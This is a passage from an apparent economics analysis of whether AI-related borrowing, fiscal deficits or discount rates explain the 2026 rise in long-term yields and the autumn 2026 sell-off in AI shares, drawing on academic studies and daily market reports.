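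In *The Global Debt Shock*, Brooks (2026) also doubts that American growth and AI are the cause, because yields have risen in France, Japan, Italy and the UK too. American growth and AI may still explain part of the rise abroad, since capital moves between countries. Hyperscalers have also sold long bonds in euros, yen and sterling, including a hundred-year sterling bond from Alphabet. But that would not explain why, over ten days in August, long-term yields rose most in Japan and then in the UK, France and Italy, which Brooks considers the countries with the weakest public finances.

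Brooks also points to 19 August, when the Treasury unexpectedly announced that it would buy back some of its long-dated debt. The dollar fell and precious metals rose. Worry about government finances would explain this better than an investment boom, which would normally attract money into the dollar.

### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections of early November, as investors worried about tighter regulation of data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calls this a "natural experiment". He reasons that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, a setback for AI should have lowered them. Two-year and ten-year Treasury yields did fall that week, but the 10y10y forward, which is the ten-year yield that markets imply for ten years from now, did not.

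The 10y10y forward is the ten-year yield that bond prices imply for ten years from now. Suppose ten-year bonds yield 5%, twenty-year bonds yield 5.5%, and each makes a single payment at maturity. An investment of $100 grows to $162.89 in the ten-year bond and $291.78 in the twenty-year bond. The forward rate is 6%, because the $162.89 would have to earn 6% a year over the second decade to match the twenty-year bond (162.89 × 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 291.78).

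If the ten-year yield then falls to 4.9% and the forward rate stays at 6%, the twenty-year yield falls only to about 5.45%. This is the pattern Brooks describes, in which yields fall because of lower rates for the next ten years, not for the ten after that. He prefers the forward rate because expected Fed policy over the next few years has little effect on it, so more of it reflects the premium that investors demand for long-term risks such as government debt.

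The test works only if the sell-off changed how much investors expected AI companies to borrow, and it may not have. The companies had already signed leases and supply contracts for years ahead, and a week of lower share prices doesn't cancel those contracts or the bonds the companies have already sold. Some companies might even borrow more, because lower share prices make it less attractive to raise money by selling shares, as Alphabet had announced earlier in the year that it would do.

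Even if investors expected less borrowing, the effect might have been too small to see. Suppose AI debt had added 30 basis points to the forward rate, and the sell-off led investors to expect a tenth less AI debt. The forward rate would have fallen by about 3 basis points, which is less than it might move on an ordinary day. The elections could also have raised the forward rate by changing what investors expected from the federal budget.

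The fall in two-year and ten-year yields is harder to reconcile with Brooks's claim that the sell-off had "essentially no impact on yields". Investors may have expected weaker AI investment to slow growth over the next few years, which would lower the ten-year yield without affecting a rate that starts in 2036. The ten-year yield is more commonly used to value shares than the rate starting in 2036.

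Brooks's second piece of evidence is the market's reaction to that Friday's jobs report. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by five basis points. Brooks argues that one would expect a smaller rise if investors thought growth depended on AI, because AI's prospects had worsened that week and investors would have reacted less than usual to good news about jobs. This evidence covers only one day's trading, and it concerns short-term growth more than the effect of bond sales.

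The result was different when AI shares fell earlier, on 15 October. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield by 10 to 5.43%, although two reports showed higher inflation than expected. Yardeni attributed the fall in yields to fears about AI and growth. The two moves imply that the rate for the twenty years beginning in 2036 also fell by roughly 10 basis points. This doesn't settle whether AI borrowing raises yields either, because investors often buy Treasuries for safety when shares fall, whatever had been pushing yields up.

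A better test would use days when companies unexpectedly change their borrowing plans, rather than days when their shares fall. Lu and Xia's study of bond announcements comes closer to this and found a small effect.

### What each answer would mean for AI shares

If AI borrowing is raising yields, a slower buildout would lower them, which would offset part of the loss in AI share values from slower growth. The example company with no free cash flow until year six is worth $108 billion at a discount rate of 9.8%. Suppose the buildout slows and investors cut the company's expected growth after year six from 4% to 3%. Suppose also that AI borrowing had added 0.3 percentage points to yields, the top of the range of estimates, and that the slowdown removes all of it.

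| | Discount rate | Growth after year six | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 9.8% | 4% | $108bn | |
| Slowdown, yields ease | 9.5% | 3% | $98bn | −10% |
| Slowdown, yields stay high | 9.8% | 3% | $92bn | −15% |

Lower yields offset only about a third of the loss. A company outside AI with the same cash flows would keep its 4% growth and gain 7% from the lower discount rate, so a slower buildout would mainly benefit shareholders of companies outside AI.

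No single hyperscaler has much reason to slow its borrowing to lower yields. If a $25 billion bond sale raised yields by 4 basis points, the company would pay about $10 million a year more on those bonds, which is trivial compared with the profit it hopes to make. Other borrowers would bear most of the cost. The largest is the government, which owes $40 trillion, according to Ma. Paying an extra 0.3 percentage points on all that debt would eventually add $120 billion a year to its interest bill, and so to the deficit. AI borrowing could therefore be responsible for some of the deficit's effect on yields too.

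If investment demand is the main cause, yields would also fall in a slowdown, but they would fall because investors expected a weaker economy. Many companies outside AI would then grow more slowly too, so they would gain less from the lower discount rate.

If deficits are the cause, a slower buildout would do little to lower yields, and the bottom row of the table applies. AI companies could still cut their interest bills by borrowing less, but investors would keep discounting their profits at the higher rate until they worried less about the government's finances.

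## How strongly share prices have responded to yields in the past

In the valuation formulas, adding one percentage point to the discount rate lowers the value of a fast-growing company by a fifth or more. Share prices have fallen by that much in the past, but only after certain kinds of rises in interest rates. Over the whole period since 1990, there has been almost no relationship between the ten-year yield and share prices in the US.

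### Surprise decisions by the Fed

Investors usually expect changes in the Fed's policy rate, so share prices have already adjusted by the time the changes happen. In *What Explains the Stock Market's Reaction to Federal Reserve Policy?*, Bernanke and Kuttner (2004) therefore identified surprises using federal funds futures, contracts whose price reflects the average policy rate that traders expect over a month. If the rate implied by the futures moves on the day of a decision, at least part of the decision was a surprise.

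A Fed decision partway through a month affects only the days that remain, so the surprise is larger than the change in the implied average. For example, if the Fed acts on day 10 of a 30-day month, the new rate applies for only 20 days. A rise of 0.10 percentage points in the implied average then means a surprise of 0.10 × 30/20 = 0.15 points.

Bernanke and Kuttner studied 131 days between June 1989 and December 2002 when the Fed met or changed its interest rate target. On average, a surprise increase of one percentage point lowered US share prices by 4.7% that day, or about 1% for a surprise of a quarter of a point. The part of each change that traders had expected made little difference. Market prices had implied a 92.7% chance of the September 2026 increase, so less than 0.02 percentage points of it was a surprise. Based on the average response, that would have lowered share prices by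 less than 0.1%.

The 4.7% figure depends heavily on six unusual days. On one of them, in August 1991, shares jumped because an attempted coup in Russia had ended. Without those six days, the response is only 2.6%, and surprises account for 5% of the variation in share prices on decision days instead of 17%. The response also depends on how long investors expect the change to last. When a surprise moved the expected rate three months ahead by the same amount, the response was 6.2%. Share prices did not respond significantly when the Fed had merely acted sooner or later than expected.

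In monthly data, high-tech and telecom shares responded about one and a half times as strongly as the market, and energy and utility shares about half as strongly. This is weak evidence that distant profits make technology shares sensitive to interest rates, because technology shares also swing more than the market for most other reasons. Once Bernanke and Kuttner allowed for that, the high-tech response was slightly smaller than expected, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal response across industries.

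### What the response consists of

A surprise interest rate increase could lower share prices by raising real interest rates, reducing expected dividends, or raising the equity risk premium (the extra return investors expect from shares over Treasury bills). Bernanke and Kuttner used a statistical forecasting model to estimate the size of each effect. In their monthly data, a surprise increase of one percentage point lowered share prices by 11.6%. (Measuring surprises by month makes them look about half as big, which roughly doubles the estimated response.) Lower expected dividends accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and higher real interest rates for less than one. A higher equity risk premium accounted for the rest, just over half.

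If that is right, interest rates themselves hardly matter, and share prices fall because investors become more cautious or expect lower profits. But the split between these causes is sensitive to the period studied. When the model used data only from 1989 onwards, higher required returns explained just 3.3 percentage points of an 11.0% fall. The method attributes whatever is left over to dividends, so the portion attributed to them grew automatically.

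Nagel and Xu (2024), in *Movements in Yields, not the Equity Premium*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using market prices that weren't available to the earlier study. They start from the fact that the value of a share index can be written as

P = B₁G₁ + B₂G₂ + B₃G₃ + …

Here Gₙ is a dividend futures price, the amount that investors agree today to pay in n years for that year's dividends. Bₙ is today's price of a government bond that pays $1 in n years. Putting new bond prices into the formula while holding the dividend futures prices fixed gives the change in the index that yields alone would have caused. For example, if the seven-year yield rises from 5% to 5.1%, a claim on dividends seven years away with a futures price of $80 falls in value from $56.85 to $56.48.

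Nagel and Xu made this calculation for 149 scheduled Fed announcements between 2002 and 2022. A typical surprise towards higher rates lowered the S&P 500 by 0.42%, and the change in yields alone would have lowered it by 0.28%. The difference was not statistically significant. They used a different approximation for a longer sample of 221 announcements, and there the actual and calculated falls were almost identical, at about a quarter of a percent. They conclude that yields explain most of the response and that the equity premium explains little.

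The second half of that conclusion is less well supported than the first. The gap of 0.14 percentage points in the shorter sample has a margin of error of about 0.28 points, so a higher equity premium could still have contributed a good deal.

The two papers disagree partly because they classify the same change differently. Bernanke and Kuttner measure the return on shares relative to one-month Treasury bills, so if investors start to require a higher return for holding any long-lived asset, their method counts the increase as a higher required return on shares. Nagel and Xu count it as a higher yield, because it appears in the term premium on government bonds. They find that the term premium explains between about half and nearly all of the yield response, depending on how they measure surprises. For an investor valuing shares from the ten-year yield, Nagel and Xu's method is more useful,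 and it favours the discount-rate view.

Changes in yields explained little of the movement in share prices around Fed announcements. On announcement days, the actual change in the index and the change calculated from yields were virtually uncorrelated, because so much other news affected both. In the half-hour around scheduled announcements, the calculated change explained about 9% of the variation. Fed surprises are also small, and they mostly affect interest rates over the next five years. If one-year interest rates were a percentage point higher in each of the next thirty years, Nagel and Xu's second method would imply a fall of roughly a fifth in share prices, similar to the result from the constant-growth formula. This is an extrapolation, because no shock in their data was close to that size.

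### Longer periods

The relationship between yields and share prices almost disappears when measured over years instead of minutes. Gormsen and Lazarus compared three-year returns on US shares with changes in the ten-year yield from 1990 to 2023. A one-percentage-point rise in the yield was associated with returns about 4 percentage points higher, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

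The study found a clear effect only for pure discounting, the part of a change in real rates that expected growth and uncertainty don't explain. When real rates rose by one percentage point for this reason, US shares returned 19 points less over the three years. Companies whose cash flows lay furthest in the future returned about 30 points less, and those with the nearest cash flows about 10 points less. These figures are close to the 11–33% in the table of multiples, which suggests that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold.

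The estimate is 19 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 34. The 74 observations span 33 years, which contain only eleven separate three-year periods. Across all the developed countries in the study, the effect was about half as large. The relationship also weakens over periods shorter than two years, partly because professional forecasters update their long-term forecasts slowly. The method therefore does little to explain why shares fell in a particular month.

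Polk and Vuolteenaho (2025), in *Purifying the Equity Premium*, are even more pessimistic about simple comparisons of shares with bonds. They matched US shares with inflation-linked government bonds, adjusting the size of the bond holding to give it the same duration as the shares. The return on shares minus the return on these bonds had a correlation of −0.91 with the return on the bonds minus the return on Treasury bills, so when long bonds lost money, shares nearly always did much better than the bonds. Polk and Vuolteenaho attribute this mostly to changes in the return investors require, not to news about profits.

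That correlation would have been about −0.92 even if shares and bonds had been completely unrelated, because the returns Polk and Vuolteenaho report imply that the matched bonds were more than twice as volatile as shares. It therefore adds little to the puzzle of why shares do not behave like bonds of the same calculated duration. A sceptic could conclude that the duration of shares is much shorter than they calculate.

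Other recent work offers explanations in which shares have a long duration but something offsets its effect. One is the cushioning effect Wang describes, which makes risk rise much less with duration for shares than for matching Treasuries. *The Response of Equity Yields to a Long Run Shock* (2026), a Federal Reserve paper, finds that news of higher long-run productivity raises expected dividend growth, especially at growth companies, and leaves discount rates largely unchanged. If investors see AI as this kind of news, AI shares could rise substantially whatever happens to bond yields, though the paper doesn't test AI shares separately.

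### Why a share's duration is harder to measure than a bond's

A Treasury bond pays fixed amounts on fixed dates, so anyone can calculate that a ten-year bond with a 5% coupon and a 5% yield will lose 7.4% of its value when the yield rises to 6%. A share has no fixed payments and no final date, so its duration depends on a forecast of its payments. That forecast may also change for the same reason the yield does, which can't happen with a Treasury bond because its payments are fixed.

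A share's price can also distort its calculated duration. Suppose analysts expect a company's cash flows over the next ten years to be worth $40 per share today. If the share costs $80, half its value must come from later cash flows. If enthusiastic investors push the price to $160, the proportion rises to three-quarters, and the calculated duration gets longer even though the forecast for the business has not changed. Walter and Weber (2024), in *Is there a cash-flow timing premium?*, argue that most established duration measures have this flaw. A high price may reflect distant profits, a low required return or overvaluation, and the usual measures do not distinguish between them.

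Dechow and colleagues' method relies on share prices in this way. *Duration-Driven Returns* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2023) instead ranks companies' durations by how fast analysts expect their earnings to grow. Analysts tend to be too optimistic about fast-growing companies, but a ranking requires only that they put companies in roughly the right order. The paper also describes Michael Weber's 2018 finding that the link between duration and share returns is stronger when investors are more exuberant, which makes it harder to treat duration as a fixed property of a company.

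*Duration-Driven Returns* also casts doubt on using a single discount rate for all of a company's cash flows. Gormsen and Lazarus studied futures on the dividends of 190 companies from 2010 to 2019. After adjusting for how much each claim moved with the market, they found that claims on dividends due in one year earned about 8% a year, while those due in four years earned about 4%. The pattern was similar for fast-growing and slow-growing companies. Adding the same premium to the ten-year yield for every future year may therefore misstate how investors price distant profits.

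Estimates of duration vary enormously.

| Method | Estimated duration of US shares |
|---|---|
| Dechow and colleagues: accounts and share prices, average company, 1961–1999 | 15 years |
| Gormsen and Lazarus: three-year returns after changes in pure discounting | 19 years, probably a lower bound |
| Inverse of the market's dividend yield | About 40 years |
| Polk and Vuolteenaho: valuation model | 55 years on average, 119 at the dot-com peak |

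Predictions depend heavily on the choice of method. The ten-year yield rose by 0.8 points in 2026. If the discount rate rose permanently by the same amount and nothing else changed, a duration of 15 years would imply a fall of about 11% in share prices, and a duration of 55 years a fall of nearly 30%.

### Cheap and expensive shares

The effect of yields may be hard to see in the whole market, because changes in the economy affect almost every company. Comparing groups of shares partly avoids this problem. If yields affect share prices through the discount rate, expensive shares should lose more than cheap ones when yields rise.

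*Value and Interest Rates* (Maloney and Moskowitz, 2020) examines whether cheap US shares did better than expensive ones when long-term yields rose between 1954 and 2019. They tended to, but the effect was not statistically significant under the standard definition of "cheap", a low price relative to the company's book value. The effect was strong in the 2010s, when many investors came to rely on it, but it was reversed in the 1990s. It was mild in Japan and the UK and absent in Germany.

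The most reliable pattern was that cheap shares did worse when the gap between ten-year and three-month yields narrowed. The gap narrowed from 2017 to 2019, when cheap shares lost heavily, but this explains only a small part of their losses. In several earlier slumps, the gap widened.

Maloney and Moskowitz also compared shares by dividends relative to price, which should be a better guide to duration than book value. These results were less sensitive to bond yields than the book-value results, the opposite of what the duration argument predicts. Differences in companies' debt didn't explain the pattern either. Both researchers have ties to AQR, an investment firm known for buying cheap shares, so they have some interest in showing that the strategy doesn't depend on interest rates. But they tried several definitions and countries, which makes the inconsistency hard to dismiss.

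The asset manager PGIM thinks this is because the difference in duration between cheap and expensive shares varies over time. If so, the relationship might be strong when the most expensive companies make little profit and weak when they are already very profitable. By that logic, a loss-making neocloud should be more sensitive to yields than Nvidia, even if both have high valuations.

### 1999–2000, 2022 and 2023

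None of these studies covers the AI boom in any depth. Nagel and Xu's data end in 2022 and Gormsen and Lazarus's in 2023. Investors often turn to past episodes instead, particularly the dot-com crash and the more recent rises in yields. The table gives approximate figures, with P/Es and earnings for the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite representing technology shares. Earnings are on the adjusted basis that analysts usually forecast.

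| Period | Ten-year yield | Forward P/E | Earnings per share | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1999 to 10 March 2000 | 4.7% → 6.4% | About 24, little changed | Up roughly 15% in 1999 | +130% |
| 10 March to December 2000 | 6.4% → 5.1% | 24 → 22 | Up roughly 10% in 2000 | −51% |
| 2022 | 1.5% → 3.9% | 21 → 17 | Up roughly 5% | −33% |
| 2023 | 3.9% → 5.0% in October → 3.9% | 17 → 20 | Roughly flat | +43% |

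The dot-com boom is the strongest evidence against the idea that higher yields must lower valuations promptly. The ten-year yield rose from about 4.2% in October 1998 to 6.8% in January 2000, while technology shares more than doubled. The Nasdaq peaked seven weeks after the yield did, then lost half its value by the end of 2000 as yields fell.

Polk and Vuolteenaho's estimate of the duration of US shares peaked at 119 years, which implies a gap of less than one percentage point between the discount rate and growth. A further one-point rise in the discount rate, with no change in growth, would have more than halved the value of US shares. Investors were either becoming steadily more optimistic about growth or accepting less and less compensation for risk. In hindsight, either was a mistake, and by October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen 78% from its peak.

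Higher interest rates may still have contributed to the crash after a delay. The Fed raised its policy rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, when many internet and telecom companies were spending more cash than they earned. Once investors stopped providing new money, those companies had to cut their spending, which reduced their suppliers' sales. This explanation is closer to the borrowing-cost argument than to the discount-rate argument. But telecom companies had built far more capacity than their customers needed, which would have hurt them at any interest rate.

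Share prices followed the formulas much more closely in 2022. The ten-year yield rose by 2.4 points. Higher expected inflation doesn't explain the rise, because the yield on inflation-linked Treasuries also rose, from about −1% to 1.6%. The S&P 500's forward P/E fell by about a fifth. Since earnings forecasts changed little, the lower P/E accounted for nearly all of the index's 19% fall. The Nasdaq fell further, by a third, as one would expect if technology companies' profits are further in the future.

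Even so, the market's P/E fell less than the simple calculation implies. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 10.4% would cut the forward P/E of the earlier example company with 3% growth by 32%, from 17.0 to 11.5. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that the rise in pure discounting since 2021 pushed US share prices down substantially, but that a lower equity premium offset much of the effect. Investors may also have doubted that yields would stay high forever.

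Technology shares fell in 2022 because business results weakened as well as because multiples fell. Meta's share price dropped by almost two-thirds that year, but its profit also fell by about 40% as advertising weakened and its spending on virtual reality grew. Some companies that had done well in the pandemic were also losing customers. Attributing the Nasdaq's entire fall to yields would therefore overestimate their effect.

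The Nasdaq gained 43% in 2023, and Nvidia's share price more than tripled after the company forecast far higher sales of AI chips than analysts had expected. The ten-year yield touched 5% during the year but ended it where it had started, so these gains do not show that profit growth can outweigh a lasting rise in yields.

The months in between are more informative. From mid-July to late October 2023, the yield rose from about 3.8% to 4.9%, and the Nasdaq fell by 12%. When yields dropped in November and December, technology shares recovered quickly. Yields and technology shares moved in opposite directions, much as the discount-rate view predicts, even though interest in AI was growing throughout. The 12% fall was again smaller than most of the formulas imply for a permanent increase in yields of that size.

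In these episodes, technology shares rose for more than a year while yields were rising and halved while yields were falling, so the direction of yields doesn't by itself determine the direction of share prices. Technology shares also fell by a third in a year when market earnings rose slightly, so growing profits don't always prevent a fall.

Three cases can't show how much of a fall in share prices is due to yields, because too much else changed each time. People also remember these years because technology shares moved dramatically, and a fair sample would include the many periods when yields rose and little happened. The starting points also differ. The increase from 1.5% to 3.9% took yields from exceptionally low to fairly ordinary, whereas the 2026 increase began above 4%.

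The recent episodes provide the least evidence about borrowing, because in 2022 and 2023 the largest technology companies paid for their data centres mostly from their own cash. Some earned more interest on their savings as rates rose. Higher yields reduced what investors would pay for their shares, but did little to limit what the companies could build. The telecom companies of 2000 are a better comparison, at least for neoclouds.

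## Whether yields caused the AI share falls of autumn 2026

AI shares peaked in early October 2026, when the ten-year Treasury yield was close to its highest since 2002. The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October (楚楚, *纳指暴泻超1400点，进入回调区间，特斯拉跌超10%。AI产业链遭遇集中抛售*, 2026). By 20 November it had fallen by about 18%, and Nvidia had lost more than 40% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). The ten-year yield fell by about 0.3 percentage points over the same six weeks, so it is hard to blame the fall in shares directly on rising yields. Higher borrowing costs may still have hurt AI companies after a delay.

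### Reading shares and yields together

How shares and yields move on the same day gives a clue to what investors have learned. If they learn the Fed will raise its policy rate further than they expected, yields rise and shares fall. If they learn the economy will grow more slowly, both usually fall. So if AI shares fall while yields rise, a higher discount rate is a likely cause, and if both fall, the news was probably about growth or AI itself.

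Cieslak and Pang (2021), in *Common Shocks in Stocks and Bonds*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method and applied it to daily US prices since the early 1980s. They distinguish news about growth, news about monetary policy and changes in two risk premiums. Macrosynergy, a research site that summarises the paper, calls these the common premium and the hedge premium. Investors require the common premium for risks that hurt shares and bonds together, such as inflation, and the hedge premium for risks that hurt shares but help bonds, such as a financial panic.

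| News | Share prices | Treasury yields |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Fall | Fall |
| Tighter monetary policy | Fall | Rise |
| Higher common premium | Fall | Rise |
| Higher hedge premium | Fall | Fall |

A fall in both shares and yields could therefore mean that investors expect slower growth, or only that they are frightened and want the safety of Treasuries. Cieslak and Pang distinguish the two by comparing bonds of different maturities. News about growth or policy mostly concerns the next few years, so it moves short-term yields most, while changes in risk premiums affect long-term yields more.

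The method works less well when two pieces of news arrive on the same day, since closing prices combine their effects. It can also mislead when one cause leads to another. If high yields make investors doubt that a neocloud can repay its debts, its shares may collapse and frightened investors may buy Treasuries. Yields would then fall on the same day as the shares, even though high yields had helped cause the collapse.

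The relationship between shares and bonds also changes over time. *Bond-Stock Comovements* (Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira, 2026) finds that the prices of US shares and government bonds tended to move together in the late twentieth century and in opposite directions in the first quarter of the twenty-first. *How Did Government Bonds Become Safe?* (Antolin-Diaz, 2025) looks at twelve countries and finds that bonds began to fall along with shares again after 2022. If shares and bonds now normally fall together, a day when yields rise and shares fall is weaker evidence of a particular rate shock.

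A higher discount rate should lower most share prices, so if AI shares fall while the rest of the market rises, the cause was probably news about AI. It also helps to compare the size of the fall with the rise in yields. The example company with no free cash flow until year six is worth $108 billion at a discount rate of 9.8%, and each extra basis point lowers its value by about 0.22%. This is a generous estimate of the effect of one day's rise in yields, because it treats the rise as permanent.

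### September

The ten-year yield rose from about 4.79% in early September to 4.96% on 11 September. Investors increasingly expected the Fed to raise its policy rate, and by Monday 14 September traders put the chance at 88%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). An analyst at a currency broker told Xinhua that these expectations had been building since Kevin Warsh spoke of tighter policy in late August and strong reports on jobs and prices followed.

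This looks more like a rate shock than anything later in the autumn. A rise of 17 basis points would lower the example company's value by nearly 4%. But the evidence is thin. Choe (2026) of the Associated Press (AP) notes in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that AI shares had been under pressure for some time because investors worried that their prices had risen too far. The S&P 500 hardly moved, going from a gain of more than 11% for the year in early September to about 12% on 11 September.

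The ten-year yield touched 5% on 14 September, the same day that investors reacted to AI leaders' calls for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had published an essay over the weekend arguing that companies should develop new models more slowly for safety reasons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Nvidia fell 3.4%, and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 10.7%. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, which may explain some of SoftBank's fall.

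The 5% yield explains little of the fall, although news reports mentioned it alongside the slowdown. The yield finished the day at 4.98%, two basis points higher than on Friday, and a rise of that size would lower the example company's value by about 0.4%. More S&P 500 shares rose than fell. Autodesk rose 7.8% and Adobe 5.3%, after earlier losses caused by fears that AI would replace their software. The sector that includes Alphabet and Meta gained 2.8%. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, suggested to Xinhua that slower capital spending might reduce profits but would improve free cash flow, which would give valuations some support.

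Over the next three weeks, the Fed raised its policy rate and the ten-year yield climbed from 4.98% to about 5.3%, yet the Nasdaq rose by about 5% to its record. This is hard to reconcile with the view that yields were driving AI shares. Yields and shares rising together suggests that investors had become more optimistic about growth, as the profit-growth view would predict.

### Mid-October

The evidence that higher yields started a sell-off is strongest for 14 October. That morning's inflation report showed consumer prices 3.7% higher than a year earlier, against a forecast of 3.6%, according to AP's *US stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026). The ten-year yield briefly jumped above 5.30%. The market-implied probability of a Fed rate increase in October rose from 22% to more than 51%.

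Mikolajczak, Kumar R and Chauhan (2026) of Reuters report in *Red hot CPI report fuels AI rout* that Oracle was down 9% during the day, and that the server maker Dell and another neocloud, Nebius, were each down 11%. They attribute the falls in AI shares partly to worry about borrowing costs and partly to earlier gains in some of these shares, such as Dell's, which had quadrupled in price since January. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026) also connects the falls to the risk that more expensive borrowing would slow data-centre construction. The Nasdaq and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, both fell 1.9%. Smaller companies often rely on floating-rate loans, so the Russell 2000's fall supports the borrowing-cost explanation.

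However, the rise in yields didn't last the day. By 3 p.m. the ten-year yield was 5.189%, nearly three basis points lower than the day before, and the probability of an October rate increase had fallen back to between 30% and 40%, as 정 (2026) reports in *美 물가 쇼크에 뉴욕증시 일제히 하락⋯나스닥 1.88%↓*. CoreWeave still closed about 15.5% lower. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, find it hard to name an immediate cause and think that nervousness about AI sent investors into Treasuries, reversing the morning's rise in yields. The inflation report may have started the selling, but higher Treasury yields can't explain losses that remained after yields had fallen.

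The ten-year yield dropped again the next day, to 5.10%, despite a second high inflation report. Chipmakers fell again while money went into bonds and other parts of the market, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Churn Up Even as Tech Gets Chipped*. Yardeni blamed the fall in yields on fears about AI and growth, and cited a new estimate by the research company Gartner that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue up to 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion.

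But the two-year yield fell only slightly that day, while the thirty-year yield fell by ten basis points. By Cieslak and Pang's reasoning, this pattern looks more like investors seeking safety than a change in expected growth. Worry about AI is the likely cause in either case.

Selling continued on 16 October, when CoreWeave lost another 12%, bringing its five-day fall to about 25%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street tumbles as worries about AI trade and high oil prices* (2026) reports that investors feared heavily indebted AI companies would not become profitable in time to repay their lenders, particularly if borrowing costs rose further. This fear depends on interest rates, even if it grows on a day when Treasury yields fall.

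However, Treasury yields were a small part of the problem for CoreWeave, the weakest borrower. Its bonds yielded more than 15% that week, roughly ten percentage points more than Treasuries, so most of the interest it would have had to pay on new debt reflected the risk of default. The ten-year Treasury yield had risen by only about one point since January.

### After the elections

On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, Treasury yields and oil prices fell and the S&P 500 rose 1.6%, according to AP's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). Chip shares still fell. If high yields had been the main reason for their weakness, the drop in yields should have lifted them.

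Their losses were much larger the next day. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the usual measure of chip shares, fell 12.25%, its biggest one-day drop since March 2020, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Investors feared that Democratic victories would lead to stricter permitting or pauses for new data centres. UBS strategists thought pauses could affect about 30% of the data-centre capacity that companies had planned to add in 2028. The ten-year yield fell by six basis points to 4.84%, which would have raised the example company's value by 1.3%.

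The losses varied widely between companies.

| Company | Main business | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | Data storage | More than 22% |
| AMD | AI chips | More than 17% |
| Micron | Memory chips | More than 17% |
| Dell | Servers | Nearly 15% |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | Nearly 10% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | More than 9% |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | Nearly 7% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | More than 3% |
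| Amazon | Hyperscaler | More than 2% |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | More than 1% |

Shares in companies that sell equipment for data centres mostly fell far more than shares in those that build them. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, gave an explanation unrelated to interest rates. A hyperscaler that builds less also spends less, and may keep the business that its earlier investment brought in, whereas a supplier loses the order. CoreWeave has heavy debts but fell less than AMD, the opposite of what one would expect if borrowing costs had been the main worry that day.

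This time short-term yields fell most. The two-year yield dropped by 12 basis points and the thirty-year by three, which suggests that investors expected slower growth and a less aggressive Fed. (Brooks used the steadiness of very long-term rates that week to argue that AI borrowing had not been raising yields.)

Still, some of the fall may have come from a higher equity risk premium. All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell on 5 November, and the VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect shares to be, jumped by 70%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). Frightened investors usually require a larger premium. If the premium rose by 0.5 percentage points while the yield fell by 0.06, the discount rate would have risen by 0.44 points, and the example company's value would have fallen by about 9%.

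The elections may not have been the only cause. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that press coverage also mentioned high valuations and did not establish that the vote alone was responsible. 楚楚 adds that investors were already unsure how soon AI spending would pay off and how companies would fund it.

### Nvidia and the November low

On 12 November Nvidia announced that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after reports about his private life raised security concerns. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 14% at the opening and closed 4.3% lower. According to AsiaOne's *Wall Street ends lower as Nvidia CEO resigns; US yields up* (2026), the ten-year yield rose by nearly 12 basis points to 5.105% because President Trump had said the US did not need a deal with Iran and because oil prices went up.

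Price moves across the rest of the industry suggest that this was not a rate shock, even though Nvidia's shares fell as the yield rose. AMD rose 5.9% and Broadcom 5.5%, as investors looked for companies that might take Nvidia's customers. The chip index fell by only 0.5%, although the rise in yields would have lowered the example company's value by 2.5%. Nebius fell 16.8%, but it had just published its quarterly results, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026).

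The day is therefore better evidence about Nvidia than about interest rates. Over the five trading days to 13 November, Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). The day is also mild evidence that AI shares do not respond strongly to yields, since most of them withstood one of the autumn's larger one-day rises in yields. Some might have fallen further if investors had not been moving money from Nvidia into its competitors.

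Nvidia fell another 14% on 20 November, after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, was examining the company's accounting. AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10% this time, and CoreWeave lost 12%. The Nasdaq fell 5.3%, leaving it nearly 3% below its level at the start of the year.

The ten-year yield fell as much as 14 basis points that day, from 5.05% to 4.91%, which Xinhua attributes to investors seeking safety. Minutes from the Fed's October meeting had just shown that nearly all officials expected to raise the policy rate in December, which would normally push yields up. A survey published the same day showed consumers expecting much lower inflation, so the search for safety may not explain the whole fall in yields. The fall would by itself have raised the value of AI shares, by about 3% for the example company.

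### The rebound and early December

AI shares led the market down again on 25 November, when another high inflation report came out, according to AP's *AI rout drags Wall Street lower as S&P 500 slumps* (2026). Both causes could have contributed. The market then steadied, and by the end of the month the S&P 500 was nearly 7% above its 20 November low. AI and other large technology companies accounted for most of the gain, according to EconoTimes' *Treasury Yields and Fed Policy Test U.S. Stock Rebound* (2026).

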